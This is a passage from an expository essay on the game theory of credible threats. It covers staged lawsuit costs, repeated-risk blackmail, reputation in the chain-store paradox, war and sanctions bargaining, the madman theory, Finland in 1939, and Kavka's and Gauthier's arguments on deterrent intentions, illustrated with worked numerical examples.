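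Now suppose the case has two stages, each costing each side 70, with talks before each stage. Before the second stage, the plaintiff has spent 70 it cannot get back. It can win 100 by spending another 70, so it will go on unless the defendant offers at least 30. Going on would cost the defendant 170. Bebchuk assumes that each side is equally likely to make a final offer, so on average they settle halfway between 30 and 170, at 100. Before the first stage, the plaintiff therefore expects that spending 70 will bring a settlement of 100, which makes suing worth 30. The defendant again stands to lose 170, so they settle at 100 before either has spent anything.

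With more stages, the same reasoning covers more expensive suits. If the two sides' costs are equal and evenly spread, the case settles at 100 as long as each stage costs less than 100, so three stages are enough for a suit costing 290. Bebchuk (1996), in *On Divisibility and Credibility*, showed that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts it.

The plaintiff also does better if the defendant's costs come late. Suppose the plaintiff still spends 70 in each stage, but the defendant's whole 140 falls in the second. Before that stage, the two sides settle midway between 30 and 240, at 135, so the plaintiff gains by spending 70 to get there. If the defendant's 140 falls in the first stage instead, they would settle before the second stage midway between 30 and 100, at 65. The plaintiff would be spending 70 to collect 65, so it doesn't sue.

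New information can also destroy the threat, as Grundfest and Huang (2006) found when they reworked the example. Suppose a ruling between the two stages will show the judgment to be worth either 135 or 65, with equal probability. If it is 135, the case settles at 135. If it is 65, the plaintiff won't spend 70 to win it, and the defendant offers nothing. The average settlement is therefore 67.5, less than the 70 the plaintiff must spend to reach the ruling, so the suit is no longer credible. Greater uncertainty can restore the threat. If the two possible judgments are 180 and 20, the average settlement is 90, and suing is worthwhile again.

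### The talks between stages

Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object to Bebchuk's assumption about final offers. When the plaintiff makes an offer, the defendant can counter with 30 instead of simply refusing. The plaintiff would gain no more than 30 by continuing the case, so it has no reason to continue. If it makes another demand, the defendant can offer 30 again. The talks before the second stage therefore settle at 30 rather than 100, and no plaintiff would spend 70 to reach a settlement of 30. This argument applies the outside option principle, under which being able to leave the talks gets a bargainer only what leaving is worth.

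Bebchuk's result doesn't require equal bargaining power. At the halfway point, a settlement saves the two sides 140 in further costs, and the plaintiff needs a little over 40 of this, or two sevenths, in addition to its 30. Schwartz and Wickelgren argue that the plaintiff gets none of the saving, because the defendant keeps its money during the talks and so loses nothing by delay. This objection is strong for lawsuits, but weaker where the damage continues during the talks. A firm whose workers are on strike, for example, loses output each day it repeats a low offer.

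Later work has not settled the dispute. Hubbard's *Sinking Costs to Force or Deter Settlement* (2016) also found that plaintiffs and defendants differ sharply in what they can achieve by spending money early. Bebchuk and Klement's survey, *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (2009), still lists divided costs among six ways that a negative-expected-value suit can produce a settlement.

Schwartz and Wickelgren argue that the method does work for defendants. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and a defence would reduce it to 100 but cost each side 140. As a single step, the defence isn't worthwhile, because the defendant would spend 140 to save 100. Now suppose it has two stages, each costing each side 70. After the first stage, the defendant would complete the second, since it would spend 70 to save 100. The plaintiff could then expect only 30 from continuing (100 minus its own cost of 70), so the defendant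 could settle for 30. The defendant therefore gains by starting, because spending 70 cuts what it owes from 200 to 30. The plaintiff foresees that it would spend 70 to collect 30, so it drops the case.

W is in the defendant's position because it holds the good while the two sides talk. Suppose W values revenge at 6 points, but only if it resists to the end. It would lose 10 points by resisting, so it wouldn't resist if the fighting were a single act. Now suppose the fighting has two stages with a pause between them, and in each stage W loses 5 points and S loses 15. At the pause, W would fight on, because it would lose 5 more points but gain 6. S can then expect only 85 from finishing the fight, so W can offer it 85 and keep 15. W thus loses 5 points by fighting the first stage and gains 15. Counting both stages, S expects 70 from an attack, so W can keep 30 points without any fighting.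 But W needs a good bargain at the pause. If S could hold it to the single point it would gain by fighting on, W wouldn't start.

Dividing the threat into stages doesn't help an ordinary W, which would lose 5 points in the second stage and gain nothing. W would stop at the pause, and S would know this. Adding more stages wouldn't change that, because W would still lose by carrying out the last one. The plaintiff's threat works in stages because a court awards the plaintiff money at the end.

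### Tribute under a repeated risk of war

Schwarz and Sonin avoid this problem with a model that has no last stage. A blackmailer and a victim face each other indefinitely, and war would leave both worse off. At any time, the blackmailer can take a visible action that starts a war with probability p. If no war starts, they are back where they were, and the blackmailer can repeat the action.

In the equilibrium that Schwarz and Sonin construct, the victim pays a tribute of b points per period. If the victim pays less, the blackmailer takes the risky action and repeats it at short intervals until the victim pays in full. If the blackmailer ever fails to punish a shortfall, the victim stops paying permanently.

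After a shortfall, then, the blackmailer gets nothing from then on if it does nothing. If it acts, there is a probability p of a war in which it loses ℓ points per period, and a probability 1 − p that the tribute resumes. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing if

p × (−ℓ) + (1 − p) × b ≥ 0, which means b ≥ pℓ ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose W is the blackmailer, and that in a war W would lose 10 points per period and S would lose 30. If p is 0.3, W expects to lose 3 points per period by acting, so 0.7b must be at least 3, which means the tribute b must be at least about 4.3. A smaller tribute is possible if both sides expect S to pay more after each punishment. S will pay any tribute below 30, because W would otherwise keep repeating the action and S could not expect to escape war for long.

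| Chance of war each time W acts | Smallest tribute that makes acting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 30 |
| 1 | No tribute is enough |

When the chance of war is 0.75, W needs as much tribute as S would lose in a war, so there is nothing left to bargain over. When war is certain, W is back in Shavell and Spier's case and gets nothing. A milder threat is more credible here because W is more likely to survive carrying it out and collect the tribute. W also needs no outside penalty to make it act, because it would lose the tribute if it didn't.

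Schwarz and Sonin compare this with a manager who can only dismiss a worker or keep him. The worker needs to do only enough to make keeping him slightly better than dismissing him. A manager who can also impose small penalties can demand more. For the same reason, they argue, nuclear weapons may be less useful for extracting concessions than an air force that can do similar damage with conventional bombs, since the air force can inflict the damage in small amounts.

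For the blackmail to work, W must be able to repeat the harm indefinitely. If W can do harm only a fixed number of times, the last is a single act that leaves W worse off, so threatening it gains nothing. By backward induction, threatening the earlier ones gains nothing either. A hundred charges of dynamite are therefore no better than one if W has to use them whole and cannot replace them. A risk of disaster doesn't run out this way, because W uses nothing up by taking the risk and escaping.

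### The Chevalier d'Eon

Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London under Louis XV, whose story they take from an 1879 history by the duc de Broglie. D'Eon fell out with the French ambassador and was ordered home. D'Eon also belonged to the King's Secret, a network through which Louis conducted diplomacy in secret, even from the ambassador, and had copies of its letters. Some were about preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon threatened to reveal the letters to the English unless the king provided money and permission to stay in London.

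At first the French court thought the demand ridiculous. Publishing the letters could also have hurt d'Eon, who might have become a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments of the correspondence and vague hints of more. France gave in, and d'Eon stayed in England with an allowance from the embassy.

The fragments did only a little damage, and d'Eon could always publish more. They also created a risk that neither side controlled, because each hint might have led the English to look for the letters and steal them. But in the model, both sides know everything from the start, while the pamphlet may have worked because it persuaded the king that d'Eon was more reckless than he had thought. A single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

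### Tribute that strengthens the aggressor

When S is the one demanding payments, a regular tribute like that of the medieval cities can prevent an attack. This is less simple if the payments strengthen S, because each one raises what S could gain from war and therefore what it can demand next.

Schwarz and Sonin proved that a stream of payments can still keep the peace if each side values every additional point as much as the last. In one of their examples, war is worth 1 point per period to an aggressor that receives nothing, and 1 + c ÷ (c + 1) to one that receives c. The payments rise towards about 1.62 points, where they are worth as much to the aggressor as war. The aggressor accepts smaller payments at first because it expects them to grow.

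The arrangement can fail if each further loss hurts the payer more than the last. In another example, every point of tribute adds a full point to what the aggressor would get from war, so the payments have to grow without limit and the payer does better to fight at once. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that fear of ever-growing demands explains why Louis XVI of France and Nicholas II of Russia refused compromises that might have saved them, though other explanations are easy to find.

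### Fighting with full information

So far, the threat has worked without either side having to carry it out. But *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) showed that two states may fight a long and costly war even when each knows everything about the other. This contradicts the usual reading of Fearon, in which rational states fight because they have private information or cannot keep their agreements.

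In Slantchev's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a flow of benefits. After each rejected offer, they decide whether to fight during that period. He deliberately chose assumptions that favour peace. Fighting benefits neither side, both prefer peace, and in some equilibria they agree at once. Yet in others they make offers they know the other will refuse, fight for several periods, and only then settle.

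Each side keeps fighting because it would get worse terms by stopping. Suppose the two states now share 100 points per period equally, and each can hold the other down to 10 by fighting. If they are equally patient and care about the future almost as much as the present, the worst settlement either might have to accept is about 30 points, halfway between 10 and 50. They may then fight for some time before agreeing on 50–50, because a state that stopped fighting or made a serious offer too soon would end up with 30. Both would do better to agree on 50–50 immediately, but neither can do so alone. The war cannot last indefinitely, because eventually a state would do better to accept 30 immediately than to get 50 after more fighting.

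The model separates a state's ability to bear losses from its ability to inflict them. In the example, the best settlement a state can hope for is worth about 70 points. That figure would rise to 75 if the state could hold its opponent down to 0 points instead of 10, and fall to 50 if the state could do no damage. The state's worst settlement depends on how far the opponent can push it down. A state may therefore stop fighting when it can no longer hurt the enemy, even if it could endure more losses.

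Slantchev applies this to the Vietnam War, in which both sides thought that ending the fighting early would give the other an advantage in negotiations. Neither made a serious attempt to start talks under President Johnson. A 1967 American report concluded that North Vietnam was keeping its losses low enough to bear indefinitely, while drawing in more American troops until the public rejected the war. Slantchev also quotes Ho Chi Minh's remark that the enemy could kill ten of his men for every one it lost and still be defeated. Slantchev emphasises the one enemy soldier, whose death gave North Vietnam its bargaining power, rather than the Vietnamese endurance that people usually take the remark to be about.

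In 1945, Japan's army leaders hoped that heavy American losses in an invasion of the home islands would secure better terms. Slantchev argues that they gave up this hope largely because the Soviet Union entered the war and quickly defeated the Japanese army in Manchuria, which showed that they could not do the damage they had counted on. He acknowledges that his model cannot explain this change of mind, because the states in it know from the start what each can do. He offers both cases as illustrations. The model allows so many outcomes that it is hard to test against the historical record.

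### Strikes and sanctions

Similar reasoning applies to strikes, in which workers lose wages and employers lose output. Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer found that a union may strike before agreeing on a wage even if it and the firm know everything about each other. In their model only the union can impose losses, whereas in Slantchev's either state can. Schwarz and Sonin note that the two sides can settle a strike on any day, but that a war is much harder to stop once it has begun, so they treat the outbreak of war as the end of bargaining.

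Economic sanctions are often costly to the country that imposes them. *Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers, 1990) analyses when imposing or threatening them can still win concessions. Most of its results concern equilibria in which each side responds only to things that directly affect present or future payoffs. This excludes arrangements like Schwarz and Sonin's, in which the victim stops paying because the blackmailer failed to act in the past.

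The result then depends on whether the sanctions stop as soon as the target complies. If the country imposing them (the sender) fixes them for a whole period whatever the target does next, the threat alone achieves nothing. The sender may still get occasional concessions, but only by using sanctions. In one such cycle, the target complies under sanctions, the sender lifts them, the target stops complying, and the sender imposes them again.

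The threat alone can be enough if the sender sets a standard and sanctions apply only while the target falls short of it. In one example, when the target concedes nothing, sanctions cost it 1 point per period and the sender 0.5. As the target concedes more, sanctions hurt it less and the sender more, until at full compliance they would cost the target 0.5 and the sender 1. If the two sides are equally patient and care almost as much about the future as the present, the target complies about halfway, where sanctions would cost each side 0.75. A more patient sender gets more compliance. The example also has an equilibrium with full compliance, so even here the payoffs don't determine a single result.

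A sender may instead want something that can happen only once, such as the release of a hostage or the transfer of territory. Suppose the target would lose 20 points by conceding, and a point next period is worth 0.9 points now. The outcome depends on how much the target would lose per period under the harshest sanctions that the sender would bear for one period to get the concession in the next. If the loss is less than 2 points, the target would rather endure the sanctions forever, so it never concedes. If the loss is more than 20 points, the target concedes after one period of much milder sanctions, in which it loses about 2 points. Between these limits, the target may concede, or it may hold out while the sender does nothing, and both are equilibria.

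### When the weaker side cannot collect

Schwarz and Sonin's game always has an equilibrium in which the victim pays nothing. If S expects W to leave every shortfall unpunished, S doesn't pay, and W then has no income to protect by taking risks. S would like W to believe they are in this equilibrium. If both sides know when their dealings will end, reasoning backward from the last period may leave this as the only outcome. Eaton and Engers found this result when the sender and target choose simultaneously.

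Other equilibria involve regular violence. In one, the victim pays half of what it would lose in a war but stops paying for a month each year, and the blackmailer responds with a risky action before the payments resume. If the blackmailer doesn't respond, the payments end, and if the victim keeps paying through that month, it has to pay more from then on. Schwarz and Sonin see a resemblance to the Irish Republican Army's campaign against Britain, in which most attacks killed relatively few people but might have killed many more, while the British slowly made concessions. The resemblance doesn't show that either side reasoned this way, and both could have done better with the same concessions and no attacks.

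S must be able to see W's response. If W answers a shortfall with secret sabotage that S mistakes for an accident, S will conclude that W did nothing and stop paying. If W can take a risk that looks greater than it is, W has an incentive to do so, and S will have less reason to pay.

W's most serious difficulty is surviving an attack by S. The victim in Schwarz and Sonin's model can only pay or refuse, but S can also attack. If an attack would prevent further harm, a first small harm won't make S bargain. W therefore needs a way to keep doing harm after an attack, such as guerrillas who go on raiding once S has occupied the province.

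Even then, S won't pay tribute worth more than what it would lose by ending the raids for good. Suppose S would lose 200 points by ending them, and a point next period is worth 0.9 points now. Paying b points every period is equivalent to losing 10b points now, so S will pay at most 20 per period, even if it would lose 30 in a war. If S could end the raids at a loss of 40 points, it would pay at most 4 per period. W needs at least 4.3 to make a three-in-ten risk of war worth taking, so it would have to find a way to run a smaller risk.

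## Reputation and doubt about what the other side will do

A party that can do its damage only once gets nothing from S if S knows that party would rather yield, but it may get something if S isn't sure. Suppose S thinks there is a probability v that W is vengeful and will resist whatever it loses, and that otherwise W is ordinary and will yield. This doubt affects S in the same way as a shared risk of disaster. S will concede up to 30v points, so a v of only 0.2 is enough for W to get 6 points.

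An ordinary W also collects the 6 points by making the same demand as a vengeful W, because S can't tell which type it is facing. The ordinary W doesn't need a sensor or a penalty for yielding.

If v is 0.1, S would refuse a demand of 6 if both types always made it. The outcome then depends on how much an ordinary W loses by making a threat and then yielding. Suppose it loses 2 points of standing. In equilibrium, it bluffs four times in nine. One in five of those who make the demand is then vengeful, which leaves S indifferent between conceding and attacking. S concedes one time in four, so a bluff gains 6 points a quarter of the time and loses 2 points the rest of the time, which averages zero. This hurts the vengeful W, because S refuses its demand three times in four and they fight.

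Slantchev analyses a similar game between a challenger and a defender who gives in only if it thinks the challenger is at least 80 percent likely to be tough. If challengers lose nothing by escalating the crisis, the defender resists half the time. If escalating takes 7 points from a weak challenger and 5 from a tough one, the defender resists only 15 percent of the time. Weak challengers still bluff no more often, because they now lose more by bluffing, and the chance of war falls by about 70 percent. If escalating takes 11 points from a weak challenger, more than the 10 it could win, only tough challengers escalate and there is no war. A vengeful W would similarly need a signal that hurts an ordinary W more than a vengeful one, and a military parade wouldn't work because it takes the same amount from both.

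### The chain-store paradox

Reputation should matter more if W has many encounters ahead. Suppose W faces a series of strong opponents, with a separate 100-point good at stake each time. It demands 15 points from each, and every opponent knows what happened to the earlier ones. W would lose 10 points by resisting the first, but that seems worthwhile if it makes each of the others concede 15.

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows W is ordinary. In his version, W is a chain store with branches in many towns and a possible competitor in each, and it must decide whether to fight competitors with ruinous prices. In the last encounter, W has nobody left to impress and would yield, so the opponent attacks. By backward induction, the same happens in every earlier encounter, and W never gets anything. Selten found it implausible that people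 would play this way, and thought that explaining why would require a theory of limited rationality.

Two papers in the same 1982 journal issue offered a different explanation. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) kept the players fully rational but made the opponents slightly unsure of W's preferences. Let p be the probability that opponents assign to W being vengeful. In the last encounter, an ordinary W yields, so the opponent concedes 15 points only if p is above one half.

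In the second-to-last encounter, an ordinary W has a reason to resist only if doing so raises p to one half for the last opponent. Suppose p starts below one half. If an ordinary W always resisted, the last opponent would learn nothing from its resistance and would attack. If it always yielded, the last opponent would take any W that resisted to be vengeful, so an ordinary W could gain by resisting. In equilibrium, it therefore resists only some of the time, just often enough that p is exactly one half after a fight. This requires the overall chance of resistance, counting both types, to be 2p. The second-to-last opponent concedes if that chance is above one half, so p only has to be above one quarter.

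Each further encounter halves the requirement again.

| Encounters left, including this one | Chance that W is vengeful needed for S to concede 15 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

A one-in-a-thousand suspicion therefore protects W as long as at least ten encounters remain. With more than ten left, even an ordinary W would certainly resist, so no opponent attacks and W never has to fight. If W did yield, everyone would know it was ordinary and every later opponent would attack. Kreps and Wilson observe that a reputation seems more powerful the more easily it can be destroyed.

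The protection fades near the end because W has less to gain from keeping its reputation. If p is one in ten, every opponent up to the fourth from last concedes. The third from last attacks, and an ordinary W resists one time in three. If W resists, p rises to one quarter, and the next opponent concedes two times in three. That chance of a concession is worth 10 points to W on average, the same amount it lost by resisting.

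W also has to care enough about the future. If a point in the next encounter is worth less than 0.4 points now, an ordinary W yields to the first attack, because even an endless series of 15-point concessions would be worth less than the 10 points W would lose by fighting. Opponents accept smaller demands more easily, but W gains less from each concession. If W asks for 6 points, it needs at least two later concessions to make up for one fight. This complicates the last few encounters, but opponents still concede when enough encounters remain.

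### How much depends on the doubt

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced Selten's result to the assumption that W's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In their model, the opponents think there is a small chance that W follows a simple rule, such as always resisting, without weighing the losses. The losses from resisting also vary from one W to another. Those that lose least resist longest, and more Ws become willing to yield as the end approaches.

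W can deter its opponents even if they all know it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Each opponent then expects W to resist in order to impress the rest, and so leaves W alone. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with this observation.

Such a small doubt can change behaviour a great deal, which is somewhat worrying. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any behaviour by choosing the right small doubt, and they pointed out that game theory does not help in choosing it. If S slightly suspected that W might be a pacifist, W would gain nothing from the suspicion. In these models, an ordinary W can rationally resist, but whether a particular W would do so depends on what its opponents suspect.

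### When S has a reputation too

So far, only S has been unsure what kind of opponent it faces. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single opponent that returns repeatedly and might be stubborn, attacking even if W is sure to resist. An ordinary S then wants W to think it is stubborn, and an ordinary W wants S to think it is vengeful. They may fight for some time, each hoping the other will give up first.

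In the continuous-time version of the model, one side may give way at the start, and their reputations determine which. Let q be the probability that S is stubborn. With the losses in the 100-point example, S is the side that may give way if p is greater than q raised to the power (30 − x)/10, where x is W's demand. If x is 15 and q is 1 percent, p only has to be above 0.1 percent. If x is 20, p has to be above q, and if x is higher, p has to be further above q. The two sides' critical risks were equal at the same demand of 20 points, for a similar reason. While they fight, S loses 30 − x points compared with conceding and W loses 10 compared with yielding, and these losses are equal when x is 20.

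W is better off facing a series of different opponents. An opponent that will meet W only once has little reason to build a reputation by fighting, so it is likely to back down if it isn't stubborn. In practice, though, the strong side is often the one with many other dealings. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) gives the example of the domino theory, the American fear during the Cold War that losing one country to communism would endanger others. S may then fight W over something of little value because other countries are watching.

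*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies two sides that may be stubborn and lose only time by disagreeing. Suppose they have 100 points to divide, and neither gets anything until they agree. The first side demands 70 and the second 60. By giving in, the first would get 40 and the second 30, so the first loses more by waiting. To make waiting worthwhile for the first side, the second must be a third more likely to give in at any moment than the first is. So if the second side holds out, the first becomes convinced that the second is stubborn more quickly than the second becomes convinced about the first.

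In equilibrium, the two sides must become certain at the same time that the other is stubborn, because a side that became certain earlier would give in at once. The first side would otherwise take longer to convince the other, so it must concede at the very start with some probability. If each side has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, that probability is about 68 percent. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it rises to 90 percent. The greedier side does worse, which pushes both towards moderate demands. When stubbornness is very unlikely and there are enough possible stubborn demands to imitate, the more patient side gets more, and equally patient sides each get about half.

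### Limits on pretending to be stubborn

S can take the good by force, unlike a bargainer who can only wait. *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), describes an objection by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that applies here. If each side would rather leave the talks than accept a stubborn opponent's terms, neither gains by seeming stubborn, and they settle as if stubborn types didn't exist. Suppose the only stubborn W that S can imagine would insist on 35 points. S would rather fight and get 70 than concede and get 65, so convincing S that it faced such a W would only make S attack. S would rather concede to a W that seemed fixed on 20 points, since S would then get 80.

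Fanning and Wolitzky also describe how much a bargainer can be sure of getting if its opponent is rational but doesn't necessarily hold the beliefs that equilibrium requires. If there is a 1 percent chance that the bargainer is committed to its announced demands, it can guarantee itself about 18 percent of the total by first demanding that share and then raising the demand to make up for any delay.

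People seem to understand the advantage of looking stubborn. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2014) reports an experiment in which subjects bargained without knowing whether they faced another person or a computer that never changed its demand. These subjects made the computer's demand more often than subjects who knew they faced a person. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreement took longer than the theory predicts. A later experiment let subjects leave the bargaining. They imitated aggressive computers less, as Compte and Jehiel would expect, but left so often that the results were no more efficient.

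### Wars between very unequal sides

Uncertainty about military strength poorly explains wars in which both sides can see that one is far stronger. *Reasons for Peace*, by Ramos-Mercado, finds that such wars are common. One side had at least ten times the other's military capacity in 25 percent of wars according to one passage of the paper, and in 35 percent according to another. In the paper's model, both sides know each other's strength, but each has a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate side fights out of vengeance or ethnic hatred, demands everything and never settles.

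Either side can concede at any time, but the talks may break down, and then the two must fight to the end. The weaker side expects to lose more if that happens. It may concede at the outset, and the stronger side does not. If they negotiate during a ceasefire, the weaker side refuses to concede at the outset with probability

μ^(1 − B_S ÷ B_W),

where μ is the chance that each side is obstinate, and B_S and B_W are what the stronger and weaker sides would lose by fighting on without talks. If μ is 1 percent and the weaker side would lose three times as much, it refuses only about 5 percent of the time. If it would lose only a quarter more, it refuses about 40 percent of the time.

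In the more unequal case, a refusal by the weaker side raises the stronger side's estimate that its opponent is obstinate from 1 percent to about 22 percent. A war of attrition follows, in which the stronger side gives way at a faster rate than the weaker one. Much as in Abreu and Gul's model, the weaker side loses more by waiting, so it will wait only if its opponent is more likely to give up. This could help explain how North Vietnam and the Taliban got their way without defeating the United States militarily. Another implication is that ceasefires make wars longer and more likely, because both sides lose less by holding out.

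Ramos-Mercado reports that the aggressor in a dispute usually has a military advantage, but that this advantage is smaller in disputes that end in war. This would be expected if very weak states usually concede at once, whether for the model's reason or another.

The model applies only when both sides would rather give up everything than fight. In the 100-point example, W must therefore be able to do more than 100 points of damage. If it can do 120, S would lose 20 points by fighting and W only 10. By the model's measure, S is then the weaker side, although it is certain to win the battle, and it is the one that may concede at the outset.

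### Pretending to be mad

If S gives way to a W that might be vengeful, W has a reason to seem slightly unhinged. This idea is usually called the madman theory, after a remark by Richard Nixon. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. Nixon led the stronger side, but the idea is more useful to the weaker one, whose threats are not credible if it is sane. If v rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the most that W can demand rises from 3 points to 9.

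But S must also believe that W won't do the damage once it gets what it asked for. Suppose S thinks W will do it anyway with probability u. Conceding is then worth 100 − x − 30u to S, so the most W can demand is 30(v − u). If v is 0.3 and u is zero, W can demand 9 points. If W behaves so wildly that v rises to 0.5 and u to 0.25, it can demand only 7.5. S may also decide that such a neighbour is too dangerous to leave alone, and attack it while the damage would still be small.

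The political scientist Roseanne McManus argued in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) that a leader may gain from seeming to have extreme preferences about one issue, but is more likely to suffer from seeming generally irrational. In the terms of the example, an obsession with a single province raises v without raising u much. McManus then compared many leaders in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) and found that those with a reputation for madness were worse at deterring challenges in general. In crises, the reputation was sometimes harmful too, although it helped under some conditions. The harm may not all come from the reputation, because leaders who seem mad may differ from others in ways that also make challenges more likely.

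In October 1969, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to settle. There is little sign that it worked.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

Strong states often fail to get what they demand from much weaker ones. The political scientist Todd Sechser compiled a record of 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001 and found that fewer than half succeeded. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), he attributed the failures to the target's fear of further demands. A weak state that gives in shows that it can be coerced, so it may prefer to fight now to get better treatment later.

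This alone wouldn't cause a war, because S could compensate W for the damage to its reputation. Suppose W would lose 10 points by resisting now but would gain 15 if S made another demand later. If W thinks the chance of another demand is 0.8, resisting is worth 0.8 × 15 − 10, or 2 points. S could avoid the fight by leaving W a little over 2 points. But if S thinks the chance is only 0.3, it sees no reason for W to resist, so it offers nothing. The two then fight, and S loses 30 points.

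In Sechser's model, the weaker side thinks future demands are more likely than the stronger side does, and the disagreement grows with the difference in power. Debs objects that the model's result depends mostly on this assumption, and that a weak state has no obvious reason to expect more encounters than a strong one does. In the standard bargaining model, both sides have the same estimate. The weaker side would then hold out for better terms in the first round to make up for what it might lose in the second. Debs attributes the danger to the stronger side's hope of winning outright in the first battle, which would spare it any later concessions. The weaker side may fight because it hopes to survive that battle and outlast the stronger side, as Japan hoped to outlast the United States in 1941. This explanation doesn't apply to a weaker side that can't survive the first attack.

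In a later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser gives an explanation that doesn't depend on reputation. A coercer that doesn't know the target's resolve has to choose between a safe demand and a larger one that might lead to war. Suppose a vengeful W would get 5 points by fighting, and v is the probability that W is vengeful. S can leave W 5 points and be sure of 95, or demand everything and get 100 − 30v on average. It demands everything if v is below one sixth, so there is a 10 percent chance of a fight if v is 0.1 and none if v is 0.2. Sechser concludes that threats are more likely to succeed against targets that seem resolute, because the coercer asks for less.

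Greater power has the opposite effect. If S would lose only 10 points in a fight, it demands everything as long as v is below one half. When v is 0.4, this stronger S faces a 40 percent chance of a fight, while the original S would make the safe demand.

### Finland in 1939

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland to protect Leningrad against a German attack. At various points Stalin asked for a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, the use of Finnish ports and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Soviets used the negotiations partly to find out how resolute the Finns were. Their negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked whether Finland might give up this or that island. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate.

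Finland made counteroffers, and Stalin softened some of his demands, but they reached no agreement. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland sued for peace and gave up more territory than the Soviets had originally demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Sechser has used the case to support both his explanations, and it fits both. Finnish leaders had reason to fear that one concession would lead to another, since they had watched Germany take part of Czechoslovakia by agreement in 1938 and occupy most of the rest a few months later. Stalin also made large demands because he thought the Finns wouldn't dare to fight and that his army would easily beat them if they did. The Baltic states accepted Soviet bases that autumn and the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, while Finland stayed independent. This suggests that the fear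 of further demands was reasonable, though it doesn't prove that resistance saved Finland.

### Giving way to one opponent to deter another

In the chain-store models, resisting one opponent leaves W just as able to resist the next. Daniel Treisman argued in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that this is often untrue. A state with limited resources may do better to give way to one challenger and save its strength to resist others. Treisman's examples include Britain, which made concessions to the United States around 1900 while it faced other rivals, and Spain under Philip IV, which exhausted itself by fighting on many fronts.

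The argument is especially strong for a weak party. Suppose W has a single charge that can do 120 points of damage, and two strong neighbours. One wants a strip of land worth 5 points, and the other would take a province worth 100 if it could do so safely. If W uses the charge to defend the strip, it can no longer deter the second neighbour, however vengeful it has proved. If W gives up the strip, the second neighbour may conclude that W is ordinary, but W still has the charge. W keeps the province if the second neighbour thinks W is at least five-sixths likely to use it.

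Appeasement is therefore safest when W's threat doesn't depend on its reputation, for example when a sensor would set off the charge automatically. It also helps if the second neighbour can see why W gave way. W reveals less about itself by giving up a strip of marsh if it has always said it would fight for the province than if it swore to defend every acre.

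## Whether rational agents carry out threats or give in to them

Suppose W can do 120 points of damage but has no sensor, and bluffs so badly that S can tell what W intends. If W thinks a sincere intention to resist has a nine-in-ten chance of keeping S away, the intention is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10, or 89 points. Without it, W expects 0 points. So W forms the intention, and S attacks anyway. Resisting would now only lose W 10 points. It was rational for W to adopt the threat, but philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry it out.

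### Intending to do what one has no reason to do

Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* begins with an argument that Kavka, a philosopher, first published in 1978. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. If the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Yet the intention would very probably prevent an enormous and unjust harm. Kavka drew three conclusions from such cases:

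- It can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because such an agent doesn't intend what it has conclusive reasons not to do.
- It can therefore be right for good people to try to make themselves worse, for example through a course of re-education that leaves them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

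Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka thinks this principle holds in ordinary cases because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects the opponent directly, and if it works, the act never happens. Some of Kavka's critics keep the principle and condemn the intention to retaliate, while others keep it and approve of retaliation. In Kavka's reading, the American Catholic bishops inconsistently condemned the use of nuclear weapons while accepting both deterrence and the principle.

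The difficulty doesn't depend on morality. In Kavka's example, a small country may deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. A rational W can't acquire this disposition just by resolving to resist. It has to change itself so that it will want to resist, and its future self then serves the same purpose as an officer who hates S.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, stressed that the problem is narrow. It disappears if bluffing would work, if retaliation is automatic, or if the opponent fears uncontrolled rage or is unsure what will happen. It also disappears if retaliation would achieve something, such as protecting a reputation. W has relied on these conditions so far to make its threat credible. The paradox concerns a W that has none of them and must rely on its intention alone.

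### Gauthier's argument for retaliating

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that W should retaliate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. It is rational for W to intend to retaliate, because this intention serves W's aims best.
2. A rational agent cannot intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
3. Retaliating must therefore be rational too.

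As MacIntosh notes, this looks like arguing that something is true because it would be useful if it were. Gauthier's defence was that a rational agent chooses the best disposition and then acts on it, even if the act itself does harm.

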